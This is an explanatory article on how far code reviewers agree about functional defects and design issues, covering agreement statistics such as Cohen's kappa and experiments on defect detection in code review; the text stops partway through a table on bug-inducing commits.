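# Reviewer agreement on functional defects and on design quality in code review

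## What code reviewers judge and how their agreement is measured

In code review, developers other than the author read source code, usually before it goes into a product. They look for faults, ask for clearer or better organised code, and decide whether to accept a proposed change. Companies and open-source projects both rely on code review, and researchers have studied it since the 1970s. How much two reviewers of the same code would agree affects how many reviewers a team should assign to a change. It also affects how much weight to put on human ratings of code, including those that AI developers collect on code their systems write.

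"Reviewers agree" can describe several different activities, and each needs its own measurement. The common claim that reviewers agree on functional defects but disagree on design is therefore plausible but untestable as stated. The reasoning behind it is that two competent people will both call a function wrong if it returns the wrong number, but may never settle whether it belonged in that file.

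### From submitted change to verdict

Code inspection, the formal version of code review, comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure with five operations and fixed roles. About four people take part: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the coder and a tester. After an optional overview, each participant studies the material alone. The team then meets for at most two hours at a time, and a "reader", usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud while the others look for errors. The moderator records and classifies each error, marks it major or minor, and moves on. The coder then fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. If the rework touched more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspects all the material again.

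Fagan wanted the inspection meeting only to find errors, so he told teams not to redesign the program, weigh alternative designs or look for fixes during it. He contrasted this with the looser "walk-through", whose stated aims included discussing design alternatives. His inspections therefore excluded most arguments about design, but they still covered smaller matters of clarity. His sample error list has a major entry for moving the wrong bytes into a field, and minor entries for a redundant check and for an introductory comment that needed expansion.

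Most teams today use modern code review, which Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) defined as informal, tool-based and part of regular practice. At Microsoft, where they studied it, the author of a change used a tool called CodeFlow to bundle the changed files, pick reviewers and write a short description. Reviewers highlighted lines and attached comments, which could grow into discussion threads, and each reviewer eventually signed off or waited for the author to act. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, gives the same general sequence: create a change, assign reviewers, comment, revise and reply, approve, merge. A reviewer who is still unhappy after the revision can ask for another one or escalate. On GitHub and similar sites, the proposed change is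 submitted as a pull request, and the project's maintainers have the authority to accept it.

In both forms of review, reviewers produce the written record together. Fagan's teams found most of their errors in a group meeting, and CodeFlow users see one another's comments as they appear. The record therefore can't show how often two reviewers would have reached the same opinion alone. To measure that, researchers have to collect each reviewer's judgment separately.

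### Functional defects and maintainability issues

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) distinguish functional defects from evolvability defects, which other writers call maintainability issues. A functional defect may cause the system to fail when the code runs. An evolvability defect doesn't change the code's behaviour but makes it harder to understand, modify or extend, or makes it deviate from standards. About 75 percent of the findings in the reviews they studied left behaviour unchanged.

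Here is a functional defect:

```python
def average(values):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(values) - 1):
        total += values[i]
    return total / len(values)
```

The loop stops one element early. Given 2, 4 and 6, the function returns 2 when it should return 4.

And here is a maintainability issue:

```python
def f(a):
    t = 0
    for i in range(len(a)):
        t = t + a[i]
    return t / len(a)
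```

This version correctly returns 4, but a reader can't tell its purpose from the names, and the loop reimplements Python's built-in `sum`.

Both functions also crash on an empty list, and that crash is harder to classify. Mäntylä and Lassenius found three meanings of "defect" in the research literature. Some writers count only code that makes the system fail when it runs, some count any incorrect code even if it never causes a failure, and some count every deviation from quality. If no caller ever passes an empty list, reviewers using the broadest meaning would still count the crash as a defect, but those using the narrowest would not. When Mäntylä and Lassenius could not tell whether a finding affected behaviour, and could not ask the code's author, they classified it as functional.

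They also counted an issue as a defect only if the review team agreed that it was one. That is a sensible rule for cataloguing defects, but it means their catalogue can't show that reviewers agree, because it excludes issues the team disagreed on.

Their maintainability category is also broad, running from indentation, which a formatting tool can mostly fix, through names and comments, to structure. Within structure, they separate reorganising existing code, such as moving a function to another module, from replacing the solution with a different one, such as a simpler data structure. They thought that spotting a better solution depended heavily on the reviewer's skill and experience. Design judgment mostly concerns these structural questions, which can have more than one defensible answer. Two reviewers could agree on every badly named variable and still disagree about design, so an agreement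 figure for maintainability as a whole may be a poor measure of agreement on design.

### Finding, confirming, judging, deciding

Finding a problem means noticing it without help. Researchers usually measure agreement between two reviewers on this task by overlap, the number of defects both found divided by the number found by at least one of them. If one reviewer finds six defects, the other finds five, and three are the same, they found eight different defects and the overlap is 3/8, or 0.375. The detection rate, by contrast, is the share of the defects actually present that one reviewer finds. Researchers usually don't know how many defects both reviewers missed unless they planted the defects or already knew about them.

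In confirmation, a reviewer judges whether a problem that someone else reported is real. The reviewer has a fixed list of reports to label, so matching labels are easy to count.

Reviewers typically judge design by scoring the code on a scale or picking the better of two versions. Finally, a reviewer either accepts the change or asks for more work.

High agreement on one of these acts does not imply high agreement on another. Reviewers can be expected to agree when confirming a functional defect, such as the broken `average`, because they can run the program to check, at least if they agree on what it should do. But being able to run the program is no reason to expect that two people reading 400 lines will both notice the loop. Two reviewers can also both see the bug and reach different verdicts on whether it should block the change, or both reject the change because of different faults.

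Even confirming a defect can be less reliable than the `average` example suggests. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code-review tools, three experts labelled 60 review comments as a bug hit, a valid suggestion or noise. Pairs of experts chose the same label for 48 to 75 percent of the comments. The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the comments. When its label differed from the human majority's, it had usually marked a bug hit as a suggestion.

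*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a study of how well specification documents match program code, reports reviewer agreement on two tasks. Three reviewers judged whether 19 of the study's probes, its test questions, were relevant, and their raw agreement was 0.895. A different panel of five judged whether reported findings were genuine, and pairwise agreement was 0.611 on the 18 findings that all five decided. The panels, material and tasks all differed and the samples are tiny, so the figures don't establish which task is harder. Some of the disagreement about the findings arose because reviewers differed on which interface behaviour the new specification should keep, which is a disagreement about what the software should do rather than whether a defect exists.

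### Raw agreement, chance and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Its weakness is that guessing also produces matches: two people flipping coins will match about half the time. Jacob Cohen, a statistician, proposed a correction in 1960. As McHugh recounts, his concern was that raters who don't know the right answer will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by one minus the chance agreement:

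$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Take an invented case. Two reviewers label the same 100 review comments as real or not real.

| | Reviewer B: real | Reviewer B: not real | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A: real | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Reviewer A: not real | 8 | 4 | 12 |
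| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 84 of 100 comments, 80 that both call "real" and 4 that both call "not real", so raw agreement is 0.84. Each reviewer says "real" 88 percent of the time. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "real" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 of the comments and "not real" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014, so chance agreement is 0.79. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.24.

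Raw agreement is 0.84 but kappa is only 0.24 because one label is very common. Suppose the reviewers still disagreed on 16 comments, eight each way, but the other 84 split evenly into 42 that both called real and 42 that both called not real. Chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.68, while raw agreement would stay at 0.84.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this with real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners judged from dogs' eyes whether the animals were fit to breed. They agreed on 88 percent of 60 left eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers rebalanced the labels without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

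Researchers disagree about whether the low value, an example of the "kappa paradox", is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, one of several works on the paradox, cites the statistician Gwet's objection that the observed frequency of each label is a poor basis for estimating chance agreement. One adjusted version of kappa ignores label frequencies and gives 0.68 for the invented reviewers. Which number to prefer depends on what the labels are for. Someone who hires the two reviewers to weed out false reports has reason to worry, because at least one of them said "not real" about 20 comments and they agreed on only four of those. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement for each label separately. For the invented reviewers, this gives 0.91 on "real" and 0.33 on "not real", which is more informative than either summary figure.

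Kappa can still be fairly high when labels are skewed, if the raters agree often enough. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) is a benchmark of whether AI coding agents follow a project's rules for contributors. Two raters judged 150 checks meant to encode such rules and gave the same accept-or-reject verdict on 141 of them, or 94 percent. Kappa was 0.72, which implies that chance agreement was also about 0.79. At that level of chance agreement, raising raw agreement from 84 to 94 percent raises kappa from 0.24 to 0.72.

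With many labels in fairly even use, the correction hardly matters. Mäntylä and Lassenius each classified the same 95 defects by type, with 82 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.79. That raw figure is slightly lower than the invented reviewers' 84 percent, and the kappa is more than three times as high. (They were sorting issues that a team had already accepted, so the number describes agreement about the kind of defect and not about whether it was real.)

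### More than two raters, and scores instead of labels

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that chose the same label. If five raters split three to two, four of the ten pairs match. It averages these shares over all items, then corrects for chance as before, with chance agreement calculated from how often the whole group used each label. The five reviewers in *Fidelity Probes* had a pairwise agreement of 0.611, but chance alone would have produced about 0.55, so their Fleiss' kappa is 0.13.

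Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat a gap between 2 and 5 on a scale as worse than a gap between 2 and 3. For the invented reviewers, alpha is 0.25, almost the same as kappa, so a very common label affects alpha much as it affects kappa.

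Researchers often use the intraclass correlation when raters give scores, such as readability from 1 to 10. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, explain reliability as true variance divided by the sum of true and error variance. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. In their example, a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8 give a reliability of 0.43.

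The intraclass correlation is a family of statistics. Shrout and Fleiss, in *Intraclass correlations* (1979), gave guidelines for choosing among six forms, and Koo and Li list ten. Two of the choices can greatly change how a result is interpreted. The first is whether the figure describes a single rater or the average of a panel. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so if single raters have a reliability of 0.4, the mean of ten such raters has a reliability of about 0.87. Individuals can therefore disagree a lot even when the panel figure is high, which matters because in practice one or two people review a change. The second choice is between absolute agreement and consistency. If one reviewer always scores a point lower than another, their scores are perfectly consistent but not in perfect absolute agreement.

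The intraclass correlation has a problem similar to the common-label problem. Koo and Li warn that a low value can reflect samples that are too alike. If people score ten functions of nearly equal readability, the correlation will be low even if no two scores are far apart.

It is therefore risky to test the claim about defects and design by comparing coefficients. Suppose one study finds a kappa of 0.3 for "is this bug real?", where reviewers say yes to 90 percent of the reports, and another finds 0.3 for "is this design acceptable?", where they say yes half the time. The reviewers in the first study disagree on about 13 percent of items and those in the second on 35 percent.

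## How many defects reviewers find and how often they find the same ones

All of those coefficients require a list of items that every rater has labelled. Reviewers looking for defects write their own lists as they read, and a defect that nobody notices is never listed. Before asking whether two reviewers agree about the defects in a change, it helps to know how many of them each reviewer finds, because the detection rate limits how much their lists can overlap.

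### A model with equal, independent reviewers

Suppose every reviewer finds any given defect with probability p, and what one reviewer finds has no effect on what another finds. One reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The share of defects that at least one of them finds is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Two reviewers both find a defect with probability p², and at least one of them finds it with probability 2p − p². The overlap is the first of these divided by the second:

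$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

If a change has 20 defects and each reviewer independently finds each defect with probability p = 0.3, a reviewer finds 6 on average. Two reviewers both find 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 of them and together find 6 + 6 − 1.8 = 10.2, so the overlap is 1.8/10.2, or 18 percent. A third reviewer raises the total to 20 × (1 − 0.343), about 13, adding 2.9 defects, compared with 4.2 for the second. A team would need nine such reviewers to expect to find 95 percent of the defects.

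The overlap in this example is only 18 percent because each reviewer misses 70 percent of the defects, not because the reviewers disagree. They could have identical standards, and either might accept all 20 defects as real if someone pointed them out. In this model, overlap depends only on the share of defects each reviewer finds, and it doesn't reach one half until that share is two thirds.

Two reviewers can appear to agree because they both missed the same bug. If each independently finds a particular bug 10 percent of the time, they agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent of the time, but both miss it 81 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa is 0 because the reviewers are independent, and when at least one finds the bug, both do only about 5 percent of the time (0.01/0.19). Two approvals without comments look the same in the record whether the change is clean or both reviewers missed a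 bug, so counting matching approvals as agreement gives a high figure even for reviewers who find almost nothing.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software researchers have tried the same method, capture-recapture, on code inspections. Say reviewer A finds 10 defects, reviewer B finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. B found 4 of A's 10, or 40 percent. If B is equally good at finding the defects that A missed, then B's 8 defects are 40 percent of the total, and the total is 20:

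$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{finds of A} \times \text{finds of B}}{\text{shared finds}} = \frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

The two lists hold 14 different defects, so about 6 remain that neither reviewer saw.

Everything rests on that "if". The table below works through four invented pairs of reviewers, each looking at 20 defects, with average results.

| How the reviewers detect | A finds | B finds | Shared | Found by either | Overlap | Estimated total |
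| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both find every defect with probability 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 18% | 20 |
| Unequal skill: A 0.5 and B 0.1 on every defect | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 9% | 20 |
| Easy and hard defects: both 0.5 on ten and 0.1 on the other ten | 6 | 6 | 2.6 | 9.4 | 28% | 14 |
| Specialists: A 0.5 on ten and 0.1 on the rest, B the reverse | 6 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 9% | 36 |

Unequal skill between reviewers lowers the overlap but doesn't bias the estimate. The estimate is biased when some defects are easier to find than others. If ten of 20 defects are easy for everyone and the rest are hard, A's list consists mostly of easy ones, so B's success rate on that list overstates B's skill. The estimate falls to 14, and most of the missing defects are hard ones. In general, if both reviewers find the same defects easy, the estimate is close to the true total divided by 1 + c², where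 c is the standard deviation of p across the defects divided by its mean, so it is always too low unless every defect is equally easy.

That error matters because it makes a review look more complete than it is. Two reviewers whose lists largely match seem to have found nearly everything, but they may have found only the defects that are easy to find. Specialists produce the opposite error, an overestimate, because they find so few of the same defects that the estimate rises to 36.

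In the overlap column, a strong reviewer paired with a weak one gets 9 percent, and so do two equally productive specialists. You can't identify the type of pair from the overlap alone.

### Experiments with known faults

To measure p directly, researchers need a program whose faults they already know. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four programs of at most 365 lines each: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a bibliographic database. The programs contained 34 known faults in total, some made during the original programming and some planted. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals, with an average of ten years of experience, from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation.

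Each participant worked on three of the programs, using a different technique on each. In code reading, they worked out what each small block did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification and ran the program. In structural testing, they wrote tests that would execute every statement. The source code had no comments, which Basili and Selby described as a worst case for the readers.

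Code readers found 54 percent of the faults on average, functional testers found about as many, and structural testers found 41 percent. Among the professionals, code readers found 16 percentage points more of the faults than the two testing groups, although these programmers mostly used functional testing in their jobs and believed it was the most effective of the three techniques.

Individual scores on a program ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the three techniques, and the standard deviation among code readers was 29 points. Chance accounts for part of this spread. Each program held only six to twelve faults, so even if every code reader had a 0.54 probability of finding each fault, the standard deviation would be about 18 points. Some programs were also harder than others, which raises the expected figure to roughly 23. The rest must come from real differences between readers, or from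 faults that a reader tends to find or miss together.

The list operations are a good example of such a cluster. With a one-element list, the function for reading the first element returned zero, the emptiness check returned true, the deletion function deleted nothing, and the length function returned one less than the actual length. These four of the program's seven faults appear to come from a single confusion about where the list ends. A reader who understood the confusion had a good chance of finding all four, while other readers could easily miss them all, and the simple model doesn't account for this.

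The assumption that all defects are equally hard to find also fails. Across all techniques, the professionals found about 75 percent of the faults in the list operations, 47 percent in the text formatter and 28 percent in the database. Code readers found 71 percent of computation faults, where the program calculates a value wrongly, but only 21 percent of data faults, where it misuses a data structure. Under the formula, those rates imply an overlap between two readers of about 55 percent for computation faults and about 12 percent for data faults. The 21 percent comes from just three faults, so that figure is imprecise. Even among functional defects, how often two readers would independently find the same ones depends heavily on which defects they are.

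Most code readers missed even trivial faults. For example, fewer than one in five reported the misspelling in the text formatter's error message "word to long".

Testers who ran the program also missed faults. Basili and Selby recorded the testers' inputs, so they could work out which faults had produced visibly wrong output. Testers reported only 70 percent of those faults. People can confirm a defect from wrong output only if they compare it with the correct output.

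Participants were also poor judges of what they had missed. The professionals thought they had found 75 percent of the faults, but on average they had found 50 percent. Code readers estimated better than testers. Their estimates correlated with their actual scores at 0.79, compared with 0.57 for structural testers and no significant correlation for functional testers. A code reader who thinks a review went badly is therefore probably right.

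Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections of the same piece of code by industrial engineers over three years. Individual engineers found about 53 percent of the faults on average, and the number they found per unit of time varied by a factor of ten. Checklists, which are supposed to reduce such differences by telling everyone where to look, gave no statistically significant improvement.

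If p were 0.53 for every reviewer and every defect, two reviewers would together find 78 percent of the faults, with an overlap of 36 percent. But the figure varies with the code, and the professionals' scores ranged from 28 to 75 percent across three programs. The 0.53 figure also may not hold for code review in general, because both experiments used code whose faults researchers knew in advance, and the programs in Basili and Selby's experiment were short enough to read in one sitting.

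On this evidence, reviewers' experience accounts for only a little of the spread. Basili and Selby classed eight of the 32 professionals as advanced and thirteen as junior, based on years of experience, degree and their managers' suggestions. The advanced group found 5.0 faults per program and the juniors 3.9. Across all participants, years of professional experience correlated with faults found at only 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The two student groups scored 55 and 40 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for the professionals. This gives some reassurance about the wider literature, since Fronza, Hellas and colleagues found in *Code Reviews, Software Inspections, and Code Walkthroughs* that about half of 75 empirical papers on code review had studied students or novices.

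The text formatter came from an earlier experiment by Myers (1978), *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, in which 59 experienced professionals used seven methods to look for errors in a small program. When Basili and Selby reused it, they kept the faults on Myers's list except for some of the more controversial ones. That was sensible, since disputed faults are a poor basis for measuring detection, but their detection rates therefore leave out some of the faults that reviewers must both notice and judge to be faults.

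Myers also reported "a tremendous amount of variability" among his participants, and the types of error they caught depended on the method they used. Counting both errors found and cost, the most effective arrangements were pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. Working separately keeps one person's reading from influencing the other's, so their findings are independent, as the model assumes. Pooling also helps most when the two lists differ. In modern code review, a second reviewer who reads the first one's comments before starting loses some of that advantage.

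### Reviewers at work on the same code

The three experiments above give detection rates for known faults, but none gives a measured overlap between two people reading the same code. The best evidence on overlap comes from a telephone-switch project at Lucent Technologies, where Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale*, followed 88 inspections over 18 months. The code was new C++ for a compiler, in units averaging about 300 lines. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, whom the researchers drew at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, with six others helping at busy times. Each reviewer read the code alone and wrote down suspected defects before the team met.

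Two other inspection studies by the same researchers often come up in the same discussions, but neither looked at code inspections. In an earlier experiment, Porter had graduate students inspect requirements specifications, and Votta's industrial case study covered 50 design inspections.

Because the Lucent developers were building a real product, nobody knew how many defects it contained. Porter and colleagues tried to estimate the number with capture-recapture, but dropped the method because reviewers often found completely different defects, and the formula divides by zero when reviewers have no defects in common.

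Overlap was measured as the number of defects that more than one reviewer found while reading alone, divided by all the defects the team found at that stage. The median was 0 for both teams of two and teams of four. When two separate teams inspected the same code, they also found almost none of the same defects.

The median overlap of zero for two-person teams could arise even with ordinary, independent reviewers. The inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or three or four in a 300-line unit. Reviewers raised about 30 percent of all defects only at the meeting, which leaves perhaps three found in solitary reading. If each reviewer finds a defect with probability 0.3, both reviewers find an average of 18 percent of the defects that either one finds. The chance that they share none of three finds is then 0.824³, or 56 percent, so more than half of such teams would record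 an overlap of exactly zero.

The same explanation fails for the teams of four. With four independent reviewers and p = 0.3, two or more people would find nearly half of the defects on the combined list, and only about one in six teams that listed three defects would have no overlap. For the median overlap to be zero, p would have to be about 0.13 or lower. Detection that low is believable, because few of the developers had much experience with C++. The reviewers may instead have behaved like the specialists in the table, each good at finding defects that the others tended to miss. Without the true number of defects, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

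Two reviewers found more defects than one did, but four found no more than two did, although either explanation suggests that larger teams should have done much better. In the simple model with p = 0.3, going from two reviewers to four raises the share of defects found from 51 to 76 percent, and the gain should be even larger when reviewers rarely find the same defects.

Porter and colleagues attributed the loss to the meeting. Members of four-person teams had each found as many defects alone as members of two-person teams, but the larger teams then rejected more of the suspected defects that individuals brought in, possibly including real ones. They also found no more new defects in their meetings than the smaller teams did. If Porter and colleagues are right, the model's arithmetic applies to what reviewers notice, but a team can lose part of the gain when it decides what to keep. The comparison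 rests on 13 four-person and 26 two-person inspections of code units that varied a good deal, so a real advantage for larger teams could have gone undetected.

Meetings also make overlap harder to measure, because a defect first noticed there can't be credited to a single reviewer. In the Lucent inspections, 30 percent of defects first came up in the meeting, compared with about 5 percent in Votta's design inspections. Porter and colleagues suggested that design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly, or that their larger teams had already found more defects before they met.

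Porter and colleagues counted only what they called true defects and left out changes made purely for readability or coding standards. They observed that most style issues came from conflicts between reviewers over conventions, so some reviewers always reported them and others never did. True defects had a clear definition, and reviewers always reported them. This reasoning is close to the common claim about functional defects and design, but because the analysis excluded style issues, the data don't show whether two reviewers were more or less likely to raise the same style issue than the same true defect. "Always reported" can also only describe reviewers who had noticed the defect, and the other reviewer of the same 300 lines usually had not.

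## Why functional defects pass review

Reviewers miss functional defects even in short changes that they can understand without knowing the rest of the program. To find out why, researchers have planted bugs in small changes and counted how many people found each bug, varying one condition at a time, such as the order of the files.

### File order and limited attention

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) cites an earlier study of his in which reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews and went to the next file in the list in almost 40 percent of their moves between files.

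Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether the order of files in a change affects which bugs people find. They wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the 106 participants. One bug was a boundary mistake. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program apply the default shipping surcharge to British orders on top of the correct one.

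When the boundary mistake was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants (61 percent) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it was in the last. For the missing `break`, the rates were 52 and 43 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought that file position had not affected them.

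Of the participants, 26 found both bugs, 26 found only the boundary mistake, 24 found only the missing `break` and 30 found neither. Finding one bug didn't predict finding the other, so the participants didn't divide into careful and careless reviewers.

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files that appeared later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines and for test files. Reviewers may have had less to say about those files, so the experiment is better evidence on missed bugs, but it shows a clear effect for only one of the two bugs.

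Reviewers can also choose which code to read first. For *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues collected 154 reviews of changes to JPacman, a small open-source project, from 92 developers. The changes included production code, which is the program itself, and test code, which checks it. The researchers planted bugs and maintainability issues in both. Some participants saw the tests first, some the production code first, and some only the production code.

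| | Production bugs found | Production maintainability issues found | Test bugs found | Test maintainability issues found | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production only | 28% | 18% | – | – | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice as many test bugs as those who started with the production code, but fewer than half as many maintainability issues in the production code. The differences in production bugs found, test maintainability issues found and time taken were not statistically significant.

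All but the last row look like a fixed amount of attention moving from one place to another. The last row doesn't quite fit, because reviewers with no tests to read should have had attention to spare, but they stopped sooner and found no more production bugs than the others. Whatever the order, reviewers found a third or less of the production bugs, although the review tool constantly reminded them that finding bugs and maintainability issues was the goal.

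Reviewers give each file less attention when a change is larger. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, estimated from 330,343 merged pull requests that each additional file lowers the odds of any one file receiving a comment by 8.7 percent. At that rate, the odds for a file in a ten-file change are about half those for a file in a two-file change. At Microsoft, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, found that the share of useful comments fell as changes grew, but the drop was noticeable only from about 20 files.

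To find some defects, a reviewer must also keep several separate pieces of code in mind. For *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small and two larger changes. According to Fregnan and colleagues, participants with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, were better at finding defects spread over separate places in the code, but the link with other kinds of defect was weak. Participants also performed significantly better on small changes, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

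### Messy code and unfamiliar code

Maintainability issues might make reviewers miss bugs. Albayrak and Davenport tested this in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections* (2010). They gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java with six planted functional defects. Each student used a checklist to inspect one of four versions of the code and reported naming, indentation and functional defects.

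| Planted maintainability issues | Functional defects found (of 6) | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| 10 naming | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| 10 indentation | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| 4 indentation and 6 naming | 1.63 | 6.96 |

Students with badly indented code found about 25 percent fewer functional defects than the rest. Bad names made no difference, even though writing up the ten naming issues also took time, which suggests that poor indentation made the code harder to follow. The evidence for this effect is weak because its p-value of 0.042 would not be significant after correcting for even two tests, the assignment to groups was not fully random, and the students had never inspected code before. Students made the most false reports when the code had both kinds of issue, but those with the clean version made more than those with only one kind, which is hard to explain. Every group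 reported at least twice as many false defects as real ones.

None of these experiments tests what happens when a reviewer doesn't know the surrounding system. Fregnan and colleagues made their change self-contained to exclude this factor. In practice, knowing the system must matter for some bugs. A reviewer who sees only the `average` function from earlier can't tell whether its crash on an empty list is a real problem, because that depends on what calls it.

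The evidence on whether unfamiliarity with the code lets bugs through comes from Microsoft, where developers judged which review comments on their changes were useful. They found 33 percent of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before. The share was about 67 percent by a reviewer's third review of the same part, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. Reviewers evidently learn the code quickly. But these figures are only indirect evidence that unfamiliarity lets bugs through, because a useful comment need not be about a bug, and the reviewers who return for a third review may have been good at it from the start.

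### Faults that reviewers are not looking for

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Every version of the change failed to check some user input. In the version given to 80 participants, the program put the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in commands for the database to run (SQL injection). In the version given to the other 66, the program accepted any number as an amount, and a user could gain by entering a negative one. The researchers didn't mention security beforehand.

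Of the 80 participants shown the SQL injection, 52 (65 percent) found it, while 14 of the 66 shown the unchecked amount (21 percent) found that. Each copy also contained an ordinary boundary bug, which 49 percent of the first group and 56 percent of the second found, so the groups appear to have been equally attentive. SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable pattern, and many of those who found it said it was common and easy to notice. To find the unchecked amount, reviewers had to imagine the attack themselves.

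Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked amount, only 7 did. Eight participants said they had taken the boundary bug for the vulnerability, and no one reported that bug on the second look. Some of the 20 extra finds might have come from a second look without any warning, but the experiment had no comparison group to test this. However, all 13 who found the SQL injection late said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A warning seems to help reviewers who could recognise the fault but weren't looking for it, and to do much less for those who don't know what it looks like.

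Checklists, a more routine form of prompt, gave Hatton's engineers no measurable benefit. But Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves found in a University of Zurich study with about 70 participants that they can make the search for defects more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. The results need not conflict, since a checklist that covers a neglected class of fault could help where a general one doesn't.

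In modern code review, one reviewer's comment can affect which bugs later reviewers find. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this with 85 developers in *Primers or Reminders?* and found that a comment reminded reviewers of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, without making them less likely to find other types. This gives teams a reason to keep comments visible, but it also makes agreement harder to measure. When a second reviewer reports the same kind of bug as the first, the first reviewer's comment may be the reason.

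### Tracing bugs back to reviewed changes

Experiments can't show how many bugs get through review in real projects. To estimate that, researchers start from bug fixes and work backwards, often with a procedure known as the SZZ algorithm. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, applied it to commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project's history, as follows:

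1. Find commits whose message cites an entry in the project's issue tracker, and check that the entry describes a bug that developers fixed and closed.
2. For each line that the fix changed, look up which earlier commit last altered that line, ignoring blank lines and comments.
3. Label those earlier commits as bug-inducing.

The procedure can find the commit that introduced the boundary mistake in the file-order experiment, because the fix rewrites the faulty condition, but it can't do this for the missing `break`, because that fix only adds a line, which has no earlier commit to trace. The same is probably true of the unchecked amount, the hardest to find of the planted faults in Braz and colleagues' experiment. The procedure may therefore undercount some of the faults that reviewers are most likely to miss.

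It can also blame the wrong commit. If a fix also tidies neighbouring lines, the commits that wrote those lines are blamed too, and a commit that only reformatted a line is blamed for an older bug in it. Bavota and Russo point out that large commits are more likely to be labelled bug-inducing because they touch more lines. Code counts as clean if nobody has reported its bugs yet or if the fixes don't cite an issue number.

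Bavota and Russo studied about 87,000 commits from part of Android, the office suite LibreOffice and the numerical program Scilab. They counted a commit as reviewed if someone other than its author had reviewed it.

| Project | Reviewed commits that induced bugs | Unreviewed commits that induced bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Android | 5% | 17% |
| LibreOffice | 3% | 6% |
| Scilab | 5% | 13% |

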